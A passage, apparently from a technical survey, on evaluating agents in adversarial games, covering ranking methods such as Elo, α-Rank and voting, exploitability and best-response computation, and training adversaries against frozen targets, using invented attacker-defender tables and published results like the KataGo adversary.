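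Noise is another difficulty because at very high α only the order of the payoffs matters, so a tiny error can reverse an arrow. If R4's success rate fell from 51% to 49%, its share of the walk would fall from 33% to 11%, and it would drop from first place to last. Rowland and colleagues calculate how many games are enough to get every arrow right. For a twelve-cell table in which the closest entries that need comparing differ by 0.1, their bound is about 1,400 games per cell at 95% confidence. They also propose an adaptive method that keeps playing only the pairings whose order is still unclear. This method cannot resolve exact ties, such as R4's equal success against all three defenders.

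### Voting

Lanctot and colleagues treat evaluation as an election. Each task is a voter that ranks the agents by how well they did on it, and a voting rule combines the rankings. In a Red-versus-Blue table, each defender is a voter that ranks the attackers. B1 ranks them R3, R4, R2, R1; B2 ranks them R1, R4, R3, R2; and B3 ranks them R2, R4, R1, R3.

R4 is the Condorcet winner because it wins every head-to-head vote among the three defenders, each by two votes to one. The other three attackers form a cycle in which R3 beats R2, R2 beats R1 and R1 beats R3, also by two votes to one. R4's rank depends heavily on the voting rule. The Borda count, which awards points for each place on a ballot, gives R4 six points and the others four each. Plurality voting counts only first places, and no defender ranks R4 first, so it comes last.

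Lanctot and colleagues favour a rule called maximal lotteries, which computes an equilibrium of a game whose payoffs are the vote margins and returns its probabilities. The rule always elects a Condorcet winner if there is one. Adding copies of a candidate doesn't change the outcome, and if two separate groups of voters choose the same winner, so does the combined group. Lanctot and colleagues' iterative version removes the winners and repeats the election. In the invented table, it ranks R4 first and then R1, R2 and R3 together, which correctly identifies the cycle.

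Voting uses only rankings, so it can combine results measured on unrelated scales, such as the time an attacker takes to get in and the number of machines it reaches. But it ignores how large the differences are. B1's ballot would be the same if R3 got through 61% of the time instead of 90%.

Copies of voters do change the outcome. With two extra copies of B2, R1 beats R4 by three votes to two and becomes the Condorcet winner. Lanctot and colleagues accept this deliberately, because an evaluator could not make an important task count for more if the method ignored repeated tasks. When many defenders are nearly identical, someone therefore has to choose the weights.

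### Which question a ranking answers

| Method | R4 | R1, R2 and R3 | After adding two copies of B2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 0.6 | 0.5 each | R1 is first |
| Elo | 70 points ahead | Equal | R1 is first |
| Nash equilibrium weight | 100% | 0% each | R4 still has 100% |
| α-Rank, high α | 33% | 22% each | R4 is first, but R1 rises to about 30% |
| Maximal lotteries | 100% | 0% each | R1 has 100% |

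Every method ranks R4 first in the original table, and none identifies R3 as the attacker to use against B1. More games would not change this, because they all rank an attacker by its results against Blue as a whole. They therefore measure only an adversary's general strength, and they differ in how they define it. The average uses whatever defenders are in the table, Nash averaging assumes a Blue side that plays optimally, and α-Rank assumes one that keeps adapting.

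To learn which attacker does the most damage to B1, the evaluator should sort the attackers by their success against B1 alone. Even then, the evaluator can't be sure of B1's worst case, because a stronger attacker may be missing from the list.

A general ranking is still useful for choosing a standard set of opponents for future defenders. But an evaluator who uses one to shorten the list of attackers before testing a particular system may remove those that work best against it. It is safer to run every attacker briefly against the target first and spend the remaining games on those that did well.

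### What evaluators use in 2026

Elo-style ratings are still widely used. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind and Kaggle rank 39 language models on ten games, using 147,015 matches. They fit a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each language model one rating. Their main correction gives each game the same total weight, so almost 30,000 poker matches count for no more than about 8,800 chess matches.

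To save money, Plomecka and colleagues' scheduler concentrates matches on pairs with similar ratings. Pairs within 40 rating points of each other play almost their full allowance of matches, while pairs at least 500 points apart play about 15% of it. Such a schedule can shift ratings when results aren't additive. Plomecka and colleagues checked this by replaying the scheduler on a complete chess tournament between 18 models. It used 1,462 matches instead of 6,120 and produced almost the same ranking. That is reassuring for chess, but results between strong human chess players are largely transitive, so chess may be an easy case and poker would be a harder test.

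Plomecka and colleagues acknowledge that their leaderboard assumes a single transitive strength and that its ratings depend on the pool of models. They also show that models with similar ratings can be strong at different games. In their first release, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had almost equal ratings, 247 and 243, but Opus 5 won their matchups in every board game except chess, while Sol won at poker by 118 matches to 82.

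There is some evidence that Elo works well enough in practice. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* compared methods that choose which agents and tasks to sample next, and found that Elo reliably reduced ranking errors despite its known faults. But the synthetic tests started with one true ranking and generated each task's ranking by varying it. They show that Elo can recover a true ranking when one exists, but provide little evidence about how it behaves when none does.

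Soft Condorcet Optimization, a newer method, adjusts ratings to reduce a smoothed count of the pairs that the final ranking and the individual ballots order differently. Its best fit always ranks a Condorcet winner first if there is one, and it did significantly better than Elo on real Atari results. In *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) combined it with α-Rank to compare search algorithms across more than 400 games, because they expected cycles and because scores in different games aren't comparable. Each algorithm still gets a single rating, so the method can put a cycle in a sensible order but cannot represent the cycle itself.

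*Nash without Numbers* (Gemp, Lanctot and colleagues, 2026) removes the equilibrium methods' reliance on arbitrary numerical payoffs by defining an equilibrium for players who can only rank their options. Each possible move by the opponent produces a ballot, weighted according to the opponent's mixed strategy, and a voting rule elects the best response. Under this definition, however, even two-player games that look purely adversarial can lose the zero-sum structure that makes equilibria easy to compute.

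*Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning* (Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues, 2026) computes a separate equilibrium for each context, such as a type of prompt or a group of users. Every agent with positive weight in a context's equilibrium counts as a winner there. The method corrects for the bias that arises when people compare only some of the agents in each context. It also adds a penalty term that makes the equilibrium unique and keeps it from changing sharply when the data change slightly. An evaluator could treat each defender as a context, in which case R3 would be the winner for B1. That would answer the question about damage to a particular target, but the evaluator would have to give up the single overall ranking.

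### The adversary that beat KataGo

The adversary that Wang and colleagues trained against KataGo is the clearest example of how an agent can beat one target without being skilled in general. They also tested it against several other opponents, and its results varied enormously by opponent.

| Opponent | Result for the adversary |
|---|---|
| KataGo, searching 4,096 positions per move | Won 97.3% of 1,000 games |
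| KataGo, searching 10 million positions per move | Won 72% of 50 games |
| Leela Zero, another superhuman program | Won 6.1% of games |
| ELF OpenGo, another superhuman program | Won 3.5% of games |
| One of the researchers, a Go novice | Lost both published games |
| Members of the public on an online Go server | Ranked about 17 kyu, a novice level, after more than 2,300 games |

The 72% win rate comes from only 50 games and has a standard error of about six percentage points. A rate one standard error lower, about 66%, would still mean winning most games against a program that takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

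No single rating could describe this adversary. Elo would put it more than 600 points above KataGo if it had played only KataGo at 4,096 positions per move, but about 475 points below Leela Zero if it had played only Leela Zero.

The results against humans may understate the adversary's strength. The adversary plans its moves by predicting the opponent's replies, and in these games it predicted them as if the human were KataGo with almost no search. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of human play would have helped much, because the adversary also did poorly against some earlier versions of KataGo. The adversary's rank on the public server is stronger evidence of general weakness than the novice's wins, because the rank is based on thousands of games against many people, while the novice, a member of the research team, played only a few.

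The trained adversary scored low against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, but Leela Zero has the same weakness as KataGo. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the adversary's strategy from its games and used it to beat Leela Zero at a setting of 100,000 positions per move. The trained adversary was just bad at exploiting the weakness there. An attacker's low success rate therefore doesn't show that the target is safe from the same kind of attack by a more skilled attacker.

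## Computing how badly a system can be beaten

Testing a target against a list of attackers shows only the worst result found so far. The worst possible result depends only on the target and the game, and in a small enough game an evaluator can compute it exactly.

### Exploitability and NashConv

Let p(b, r) be the probability that Red policy r gets past Blue policy b, and let v be the game value. The exploitability of b is then

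exploitability(b) = max over r of p(b, r) − v.

In the invented table, B1, B2 and B3 each have an exploitability of 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. An equal mixture of the three limits Red to a success rate of 0.6, so its exploitability is zero. A coin flip between B1 and B2 has an exploitability of 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1, because R3 gets past it 70% of the time.

A Red policy also has an exploitability, which is v minus its lowest success rate against any Blue policy. R4's exploitability is zero, and R3's is 0.5 because B3 stops it 90% of the time.

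NashConv adds the two sides' exploitabilities. The game value cancels, which leaves

NashConv(b, r) = max over r′ of p(b, r′) − min over b′ of p(b′, r).

NashConv is zero only if the pair is an equilibrium. For B1 and R4 it is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, all of it due to B1. For B1 and R3 it is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, most of it due to R3. Timbers and colleagues divide NashConv by the number of players and call the result exploitability, so a published figure may be an average over both players rather than a measure of either player alone.

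### Working backwards from the end of the game

When the target is frozen, each of its decisions is a chance event with fixed probabilities, so the best response is the optimal policy for a one-player problem. This policy need not be random, because a random mixture of policies has an expected score equal to the average of their expected scores, which cannot exceed the highest of them.

The standard method starts with Red's last decision and works back to its first. In a second invented game, Blue has two servers and turns server A into a decoy in 70% of episodes and server B in the other 30%. Red wins if it attacks the real server. It can attack at once or scan server A first. The scan is right 90% of the time, but Blue has a 10% chance of noticing it and shutting Red out.

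If an unnoticed scan reports a decoy, the weight on A being the decoy is 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 and the weight on B is 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03, so Red should attack B. If it reports a real server, the weights are 0.07 and 0.27, so Red should attack A. These choices win 0.63 + 0.27 = 90% of the time, or 81% after allowing for the risk that Blue notices the scan. At the first decision, attacking B without a scan wins 70% of the time, so the best response is to scan.

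Red has to make the same choice in all situations that look the same to it. Game theorists call such a group of situations an information state. A program that instead picked the best move for each true arrangement of the servers would attack the real one every time and report a worst case of 100%, which no attacker could achieve without seeing the decoy being placed. A best response can depend on the target's probabilities but not on the outcome of a hidden draw, so the same mistake would also give the wrong result for the equal mixture of B1, B2 and B3. If Red could see which defender Blue had drawn, it would succeed 90% of the time instead of 60%.

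*NashDreamer* (Holeček and Lisý, 2026), a paper on training agents inside a learned model of a game, describes the procedure for a neural network. Holeček and Lisý query the network at every information state in the game to build a complete table of action probabilities. They then work through the whole game tree, using the true probability of every chance event. They treat simultaneous moves as sequential, hiding the first move from the second player.

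### Where exact computation stops

The computation grows roughly in proportion to the size of the game. Li and Huang (2026) report in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* that one pass in Leduc poker takes about three milliseconds on a single processor thread. Computing the strategy that the pass checks took them 6.6 seconds, so the check adds very little time.

*Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) extended exact computation to five much larger games. In the "dark" and "phantom" games, players cannot see each other's moves. A player who tries to take an occupied cell must choose again, except in the "abrupt" versions, where the player loses the turn. The game values below are on a scale from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win).

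| Game | States | Information states | Value for first player | Time for a best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's Dice, two five-sided dice each | 236 million | 15.7 million | 0.02 | 11 seconds |
| Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 19.9 billion | 6.0 million | 0.67 | 27 seconds |
| Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 27.1 billion | 23.3 million | 0.55 | 27 seconds |
| Dark Hex, 3×3 | 19.1 billion | 6.1 million | 1.00 | 47 seconds |
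| Abrupt Dark Hex, 3×3 | 29.3 billion | 27.3 million | 0.38 | 47 seconds |

OpenSpiel's general-purpose routine ran out of memory on all five, on a machine with 256 gigabytes. Rudolph and colleagues avoid storing the tree by using the sequence form, which describes each player's policy as a list of numbers, one for each sequence of that player's own actions. If x and y are the two lists and the matrix A holds the payoffs, weighted by the probabilities of chance events, the expected result is xᵀAy. Freezing the second player fixes y, so Ay is a fixed list, and a single backward pass finds the x that gives the highest expected result. The sequence form is about a thousand times more compact than the tree, and the program generates the entries of A as it needs them.

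Two-player limit Texas hold'em, with about 10¹⁴ decision points, is near the upper limit for exact calculation. Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011), in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, made this calculation feasible with a parallel method that can often avoid visiting the full game tree. No-limit hold'em has about 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, too many to search exhaustively. Holeček and Lisý could not compute exact values even for two much simpler games, Battleship on a 5×5 board and a 13-card version of the bidding game Goofspiel.

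Even for a small game, the exact method needs the probability of every chance event and the target's action probabilities in every situation. A simulator of a computer network or an air battle often supplies only sample episodes, and its states may be continuous. The evaluator then has to train an attacker, which gives only a lower bound on how badly the target can be beaten. There is little reason to do this when exact computation is possible. Timbers and colleagues needed 150 seconds to learn a best response in Leduc poker, about five million times as long as calculating it.

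### The adversary's share of the possible damage

The evaluator can also use the best response's payoff as a scale for measuring other adversaries. R4 gets past B1 60% of the time and the best response 90% of the time, so R4 achieves 0.6/0.9 = 0.67 of the maximum.

That ratio depends on where the scale starts. If Red scored 1 for a success and −1 for a failure, R4 would average 0.2 and R3 0.8, and R4's share would fall to 0.25 even though the outcomes were the same. Subtracting a baseline removes this dependence. With R1's result of 0.1 as the baseline, R4's share is (0.6 − 0.1)/(0.9 − 0.1) = 0.625 under either scoring system. The share still depends heavily on which baseline is chosen.

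| Attacker against B1 | Success rate | Share of maximum | Share above R1 | Share above the game value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 0.1 | 0.11 | 0 | −1.67 |
| R2 | 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.50 | −0.33 |
| R3 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| R4 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.625 | 0 |

The last column shows only what Red gains from B1's mistakes. R4 scores zero because it would do just as well against a perfect Blue side.

*AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) uses a ratio of this kind for a poker program that adapts its play based on an opponent's earlier hands. The "BR-fraction" is the program's average winnings divided by a best response's winnings against the same opponent. It doesn't subtract the game value, but that value is zero because the players in the tests take both seats equally often. The BR-fraction is therefore equivalent to the last column, and a poker program's 0.67 is a much better result than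 R4's 0.67.

Dividing a program's winnings by the maximum possible can reverse a conclusion about which opponents it played better against. In Leduc poker, the program won 1.10 big blinds (the standard unit of betting) per hand from the opponents it had trained against and 1.16 from a set it had not played before. But the new opponents were easier to exploit. The average maximum was about 1.53 for the familiar set and 1.92 for the new one, so the program won roughly 72% of what was available from the first and 60% from the second.

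The share also varies widely with the target. In three-card Kuhn poker, Murgoci and colleagues' equilibrium player wins 0.14 chips per hand from an opponent that always folds, where a best response would win 1. It wins 76% of the maximum from an opponent that always bets with the middle card, and nothing from one that bets only with the best card, where a best response would win 0.25. An adversary's share against one target is therefore weak evidence of its share against another. The share is also hard to measure when the target is nearly perfect. Murgoci and colleagues left out an opponent that a best response could beat by only 0.001 chips per hand, because sampling noise would have obscured the result.

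### What exact scores showed about training methods

Rudolph and colleagues built their five-game benchmark to settle a dispute about how to train agents for games with hidden information. Ordinary policy gradient methods repeatedly raise the probability of actions that turned out well. Many researchers believed that an agent trained this way against itself would keep cycling through the same strategies, so they had developed more elaborate methods based on game theory. Rudolph and colleagues suspected that the ordinary methods had just been run with bad settings.

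The study compared three policy gradient methods (PPO, PPG and MMD) with four alternatives. NFSP learns to beat the average of its own past play, PSRO trains best responses to mixtures of earlier policies, and ESCHER tries to minimise regret at each decision. R-NaD is a less standard policy gradient method that changes the rewards to stop the cycling. Each method was run three times with each of 50 combinations of settings per game, for 5,250 runs in total. Because the best of 50 results is partly luck, the top five combinations for each method and game then got ten new runs each, adding 1,750. Every run lasted 10 million steps, and the whole study took more than 345,000 processor hours.

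The three ordinary methods had the lowest exploitability overall and were about equal. NFSP and R-NaD matched them in some cases but usually did worse. ESCHER was never competitive, and PSRO rarely was. In the four board games, PSRO's median exploitability across settings was about 0.99 or higher, where 1 is the maximum. Training each of its best responses up to 20 times as long did not help.

The settings made a large difference. Policy gradient methods include a bonus for keeping play random, which worked best between 0.05 and 0.2, but popular software libraries set it to 0.01 or less by default. This supports the suspicion about earlier comparisons, but the new comparison may itself have favoured the ordinary methods. Rudolph and colleagues centred their search for those methods' bonus on 0.05, a value that earlier work had already found to suit such games, while they took most of NFSP's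 starting values from an example for Leduc poker, a much smaller game. They acknowledge that they tuned the methods they expected to lose, that they tested one version of each method when dozens exist, and that four of their five games are similar. They say the results support their hypothesis but do not establish it.

They also argue against judging agents by head-to-head results, which is how most researchers evaluate agents in large games. Cycles make it unclear what a win implies about strength, and they make tuning harder, since a change that helps against one opponent may hurt against another. Researchers also choose different opponents, so nobody can compare results across papers. They consider exact scores in tiny games no better, because an agent in a large game must play sensibly in situations it has never seen. In Leduc poker, an agent visits the same 936 information states repeatedly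 and must get each almost exactly right.

In their own experiments, though, head-to-head results ranked the methods much as exploitability did. The two measures differ more clearly in Li and Huang's experiments, which compared ways of winning extra money from 24 flawed opponents in Leduc poker. Two of the methods used the same evidence about each opponent and won similar amounts, 0.23 and 0.21 chips per hand more than equilibrium play guarantees. But the first sometimes played strategies with an exploitability of 2.04 chips per hand, while the second never exceeded 0.15. The winnings did not reflect this difference because none of the opponents was trying to exploit the methods' weaknesses.

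### Unequal roles and unknown game values

In many games one side has an advantage. The second player in Kuhn poker wins an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand if both play perfectly. In 3×3 Dark Hex, the first player can win every time, so a second player who always loses still has zero exploitability. Raw results in such games reflect both the player's role and the player's skill, and subtracting the game value removes the effect of the role.

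But finding the game value is as hard as solving the game. *Double Neural Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2018) avoids this in the usual way for poker, by having the players swap seats so that the two seats' game values add up to zero and cancel out. Rudolph and colleagues' formula does the same. This works for an agent that plays both seats, but not for a network defender, which never plays as the attacker.

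For such a target, the evaluator can put limits on the game value. Any Red policy gives a lower limit, which is its success rate against the Blue policy that handles it best. R3 gives a lower limit of 0.1, so B1's exploitability is at most 0.8. R4 gives a lower limit of 0.6, so the exploitability is at most 0.3, which is the true figure. Any error in an estimate of the game value causes an error of the same size in the exploitability. The worst case of 0.9 does not depend on the game value, and it is the number that matters for deciding whether B1 is safe to use. The game value shows how much of the 0.9 a better defender could avoid.

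### When the game is not zero-sum

In a zero-sum game, no opponent, however well informed, can push the target's expected result below the game value by more than the target's exploitability. Li and Huang tested this limit with an opponent that recalculated its best response whenever their program changed strategy. The program's worst expected loss was 0.0633 chips per hand, exactly the exploitability they had computed beforehand. They found no violation of the limit in 36,000 hands across three games.

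The proof uses the fact that whatever Red gains, Blue loses. Suppose instead that Red can either steal data, in which case Red gains 5 and Blue loses 3, or wipe the disks, in which case Red gains 1 and Blue loses 10. Red's best response is to steal the data, and an evaluator who measured only that would report a loss of 3. To find the worst case, a loss of 10, the evaluator has to replace Red's goals with the goal of harming Blue, which makes the game zero-sum again. Both numbers are useful, since the first describes an attacker with its own motives and the second describes a pure saboteur. NashConv still measures how much the players could gain by changing their policies, but it is no longer an upper bound on the damage to Blue. Different equilibria can also give Blue different results, so there may be no single game value to subtract.

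### The chess program that always resigns

Timbers and colleagues object that a strong chess program with one losing line is exactly as exploitable as a program that always resigns. They are right about chess, which has only three results and involves no chance. If the program always plays the same move in the same position, an attacker who knows the losing line can repeat it in every game. The worst case is then a certain loss, and the measure doesn't reflect how well the program plays otherwise.

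Exploitability separates players more finely in games with chance and hidden information. Folding every hand is the poker equivalent of always resigning, and in Kuhn poker it has an exploitability of 1 chip per hand. A competent but imperfect player in Murgoci and colleagues' tests has an exploitability of 0.066. Polaris, a limit hold'em program, beat human professionals in 2008 and was exploitable for about a quarter of a big bet per game, according to lecture slides from Swarthmore College. A chess program that chose at random among several good moves would also be less exploitable, because it would enter the losing line in only some of its games.

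Even in poker, lower exploitability does not always mean better play. In a version of no-limit hold'em with restricted bet sizes, Timbers and colleagues report a NashConv of 1.5 big blinds per game for always folding and 8.8 for choosing actions at random. Random play would beat always folding head to head, but it can lose a whole stack, while always folding loses only the forced bets.

Whether the objection matters depends on what the evaluator has to decide. If attackers can practise on a copy of the target, they need only one line of play that reliably beats it, so giving the two chess programs the same score is a fair warning. The score is much less useful for choosing between two systems or tracking progress. Suppose a fourth defender stops R1, R2 and R3 every time but never stops R4, and a fifth stops nothing. Both have a worst case of 1 and an exploitability of 0.4, but their average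 failure rates against the four attackers are 25% and 100%. An evaluator should report the score, the average failure rate and how hard the winning attack was to find.

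## Training an adversary against a frozen system

An evaluator who cannot calculate a best response exactly has to train an approximate one and measure how well it does. Most mistakes in the procedure produce an attacker that is too weak, which makes the target look safer than it is.

### Setting up the contest

Freezing the target means fixing its temperature and search time as well as the weights of its neural network. Many agents draw their moves at random from a learned distribution, and the temperature controls how random the draw is. Many also search ahead before each move. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (Anthony, Eccles and colleagues, 2020) reports that the agents it trained for Diplomacy, a seven-player board game, were easier to exploit at low temperatures, where their play was more predictable. The evaluator should therefore freeze the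 temperature and search time at the values the target will have in actual use.

Training an adversary against a slow target is difficult because it may require millions of the target's moves. SearchBot, the Diplomacy program that Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020) describe in *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, needs at least a minute per turn. They trained a fast network to imitate SearchBot, then trained an adversary against the imitation. This made training practical, but the adversary's score applies to the imitation, which plays worse than SearchBot. In Go, Timbers and colleagues' adversary used a fast approximation of the target to plan its moves but played its games against the real target, so its score applies to the real target.

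The evaluator also decides what the adversary can observe and how much access it has to the target. During play, the adversary should see only what a real attacker could see, but its access during training is a separate choice. With black-box access, it sees only the target's actions. With fuller access, it can look up the probability of every action or run a private copy of the target. Fuller access makes strong attacks easier to find, so it suits a worst-case test. Black-box access is appropriate when the claim is about attackers who would have nothing more. The difference may be smaller than it appears, because, as Timbers and colleagues point out, an adversary can query a black box repeatedly to estimate its probabilities or train a network to predict them. If the adversary's model of the target is poor, the adversary will be weaker, but its score will still be valid.

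The adversary's reward should be the target's loss, in the same units as the final test. If success is rare, small rewards for intermediate steps, such as reaching a first machine in a network, can speed up learning. But the adversary may then learn to collect those rewards without defeating the target, so the final test should count only the target's failures.

### Choosing a starting policy and a method

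An adversary that starts from random weights has none of the target's habits, but it may play so badly that it never wins and so never learns how to. Gray and colleagues started theirs from the target's own weights, so it played competently from the first game. But such an adversary may share the target's blind spots.

In symmetric games, an adversary should also do at least as well as a copy of the target. Ding, Su and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Finding Non-Exploitable Strategies*, trained adversaries from scratch against agents for two-player Atari games. Either player can copy the other in these games, so a best response must at least break even on average. Yet one adversary reportedly scored about −75 points against a Boxing agent. Ding and colleagues interpret scores at or below zero as evidence that an agent is not exploitable, but a score that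 far below zero mainly shows that the adversary had not learned to play the game well. Attackers and defenders have different roles, so a Red adversary can't copy a Blue target, but it can start from the best attacker already in the payoff table.

The evaluator can also choose between learning and search. A search method picks each move during play by simulating what might follow. It can attack well without any training, but it needs a simulator that can restart from any position and a good estimate of what happens after the simulated moves end. Learning needs only complete episodes and can discover long plans, but it takes more computation and may never find a first success.

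A fixed training budget makes results comparable across targets, but training the adversary until its score stops rising gives a better estimate of the worst case. Ding and colleagues first trained each adversary for 10,000 episodes, then extended the most important tests to 50,000. Most of the agents that resisted the short attack also resisted the long one, but in Double Dunk, a basketball game, the longer attack succeeded.

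Training runs that differ only in their random seed can end with very different policies, so one run is not enough. The average over several runs describes the training method, while the best run is a better indication of the target's worst case. Different training methods are also worth trying, since one may succeed where another gets stuck.

The score used to pick the best training run tends to overstate that run's strength. Suppose ten adversaries each have a true success rate of 50%, and the evaluator tests each one for 100 episodes. The standard error of each measured rate is five percentage points, and the highest of the ten will be about 58% on average. The evaluator should therefore choose the best adversary with one set of episodes and measure it with a fresh set. Ding and colleagues instead report the highest point of each adversary's smoothed training curve. Taking the peak of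 a noisy curve raises the score, but random exploratory moves during training lower it, so the net error is hard to predict.

### Why the result is a lower bound

The target's worst case is the maximum success rate over all Red policies. The trained adversary is one of those policies, so its true success rate cannot exceed the maximum. If r̂ is the adversary trained against Blue policy b, then

p(b, r̂) − v ≤ max over r of p(b, r) − v = exploitability(b),

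with equality only if r̂ is a best response.

Suppose an evaluator who doesn't have R3 trains an adversary against defender B1 from the invented table, and the adversary gets through in 75% of 2,500 fresh episodes. The standard error is 0.9 percentage points, so the evaluator can be 95% confident that B1's worst case is at least 73.6%. With a game value of 0.6, the estimated exploitability is at least 0.15. The true figure within the table is 0.3, because R3 would get through in 90% of episodes, but the evaluator can't infer that from the 75% result.

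An evaluator can safely subtract the game value only if they know it or have an upper limit on it, because subtracting too low a value would overstate the exploitability. In a large game with unequal roles, finding an upper limit requires knowing the worst case of some Blue policy, which is the problem the evaluator was already trying to solve. It is therefore safer to report only the bound on the worst case.

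An estimate can be more than a lower bound if its error is guaranteed to stay within a known limit. *Virtual Double Oracle* (2026), a paper on computing equilibria, considers a calculation that gives this guarantee for each side's best-response value. The sum of the two values is then the total exploitability of both sides, to within the sum of the two error limits. Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't provide such a guarantee.

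### Local best response in poker

Viliam Lisý and Michael Bowling introduced local best response in 2016 to test poker programs too large for exact calculation. The method uses search, without training, and tracks how likely the target is to hold each possible hand, given the target's policy and its bets so far. For each action it could take, it looks a short way ahead, then estimates the outcome by assuming that the players only check or call until they show their cards. It chooses the action with the highest estimate.

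Local best response is fast and takes little code, and it exposed weaknesses in many winners of the annual computer poker competition. But its strength depends on how well the hand-made rule fits the target. In two-player limit hold'em, it wins 99% of the maximum from a player that always calls, because the rule describes that player exactly, but only 65% of the maximum from a player that acts at random.

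The results also depend heavily on which bet sizes the method may use. Timbers and colleagues cite a study in which the score against one fixed policy ranged from a loss of 867 thousandths of a big blind per hand to a win of 46. With 56 bet sizes available throughout, local best response beat Slumbot, a strong no-limit hold'em program, by 763 thousandths of a big blind per hand. When Lisý and Bowling allowed the method only to check or call in the first two betting rounds, it won by 3,763. A true best response could not gain from having fewer options, because it could ignore the extra ones. The improvement therefore shows that the rule's estimates for early bets were wrong. All these scores are valid lower bounds, so the evaluator should keep the highest.

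### Search with a learned value function

Timbers and colleagues kept the tracking of hidden states and replaced the hand-made rule with a neural network that learns from play. Their method builds on Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations by simulation and spends most of its effort on the promising ones. At each of its turns, the adversary does the following:

1. It uses the target's policy and its own observations to calculate the exact probability of every hidden state, and draws one state at random from those probabilities.
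2. It simulates play from that state. On its own turns, it favours actions that have done well so far, actions that the network recommends and actions it has rarely tried. On the target's turns, it draws an action from the target's policy.
3. When the simulation reaches a position that is new to the search, the network estimates the final result, and the search updates its averages.
4. After many simulations, typically 800, it chooses an action according to how often the search tried each one.

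The earlier game with two servers shows why the first step matters. Blue makes server A the decoy 70% of the time. A search that treated both arrangements as equally likely would rate an immediate attack on A the same as one on B, although attacking B wins 70% of the time. If a scan reports that A is real, the correct weights are 0.27 for A being real and 0.07 for A being the decoy, so about 79% of the simulations should place the real server at A. Standard tree search for hidden information doesn't draw from these probabilities, and it may never reach the exact best response however long it runs.

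After each game, training adjusts the network to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ πₐ ln pₐ + c‖θ‖².

Here z is the game's result and v is the network's prediction of it (not the game value). For each action a, πₐ is the share of simulations that the search gave it, and pₐ is the network's prediction of that share. The last term penalizes large network weights θ. The network thus learns to evaluate positions and to predict how the search will distribute its simulations, which improves the next search.

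The method needs a list of hidden states short enough to hold in memory. Two-player poker meets this requirement because the hidden state is the opponent's cards, but a simulated computer network can have far too many hidden states. Timbers and colleagues suggest that using a model to generate the target's actions could remove this limit.

### How much known exploitability the method recovers

The first test used games small enough to calculate exploitability exactly. In the preprint, the adversary recovered between 86% and nearly 100% of the known exploitability in Leduc poker and Liar's Dice. The lowest figure came from a neural network adversary against random play in Leduc poker. Replacing the network with a lookup table, which is possible only in a small game, raised that figure to 99.6%.

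The version that Timbers and colleagues published at the IJCAI conference in 2022 covers more games and changes several results. Each score in the table is a fraction of what an exact best response would win.

| Game and target | Preprint | 2022 version | Local best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc poker, random play | 86% | 98% | |
| Leduc poker, A2C agent | 93% | | |
| Liar's Dice, random play | 94% | | |
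| Liar's Dice, A2C agent | 97% | | |
| Limit hold'em, always folds | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Limit hold'em, always calls | 69% | 97% | 99% |
| Limit hold'em, random play | 99% | 90% | 65% |

(The preprint's text describes the hold'em game as no-limit with restricted bet sizes, but its table and the 2022 version both label these results as limit hold'em.)

The 69% against a player that always calls is surprising because such a player is one of the simplest possible targets. It never folds, so bluffing is useless, and a best response only has to bet when its hand is likely to win. The same adversary recovered nearly all of the available winnings from a random player. The later version closed most of the gap against the player that always calls but did worse against random play, so a method's result against one target is a poor guide to its result against another. Local best response was strong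 where the preprint's adversary was weak and vice versa, so an evaluator who ran both and took the better result would have recovered about 99% or more in each of the three hold'em tests.

Players that always fold or call ignore the state of the game, so the 2022 version adds more responsive targets. Timbers and colleagues made these by stopping CFR+, an equilibrium-finding algorithm, after ten iterations. In seven small games, the adversary recovered between 95% and nearly 100% of the targets' exploitability. It also beat a reconstruction of Slumbot by 1,259 thousandths of a big blind per hand. Local best response won less than that without special restrictions, but its best result, 4,020 against the original Slumbot with the same hand-tuning of the early rounds, was more than three times as large.

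### Chess and Go

For chess, the preprint's targets were copies of one agent saved at different points in its training. The agent learned by AlphaZero's method, which combines self-play with tree search. The adversary learned to beat the copy saved after 50,000 training steps, but not the copies saved after 100,000 steps or more. Three more runs gave similar results. Timbers and colleagues believe that the adversary never won against the later copies and therefore had nothing to learn from.

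These failures don't show that the later copies were hard to beat. With search, the chess agent could defeat the standard program Stockfish at level 5 but no higher, so an evaluator could probably have beaten it by running Stockfish at a higher level. Timbers and colleagues suggest starting the adversary from a network that has learned to predict the target's games against itself. The 2022 version leaves out the failed runs.

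In Go, the preprint's adversary beat a much stronger agent, whose network won every game against two established Go programs even without search. The adversary did not pass until the board was nearly full. Both players then passed, ending the game, and the simulator's scoring gave the adversary the win. Human players would have removed the adversary's dead stones and awarded the game to the agent, but most computer Go environments leave such stones on the board.

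The agent misjudged the final position, predicting a certain win until the end. It also considered passing so unlikely that its search barely examined the move. When the search did examine it, many simulations were needed to correct the network's overconfidence, and in one case the agent passed even though its estimate had dropped to 0.23. The preprint speculates that the agent had seen such positions only early in training and had forgotten that they lose. The loss counts under the simulator's rules, so the lower bound is valid, but it gives little information about games under human scoring.

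In the 2022 version of their paper, Timbers and colleagues test two Go agents. One learned to predict the final result of each game, while the other learned from its own predictions from 25 steps later in the game. The first won only 23% of the games between them, but it was apparently harder to exploit. The adversary won about 20% of its games against the first agent and 40% against the second. They conclude that a developer who relied on head-to-head results might choose the agent that is easier to exploit.

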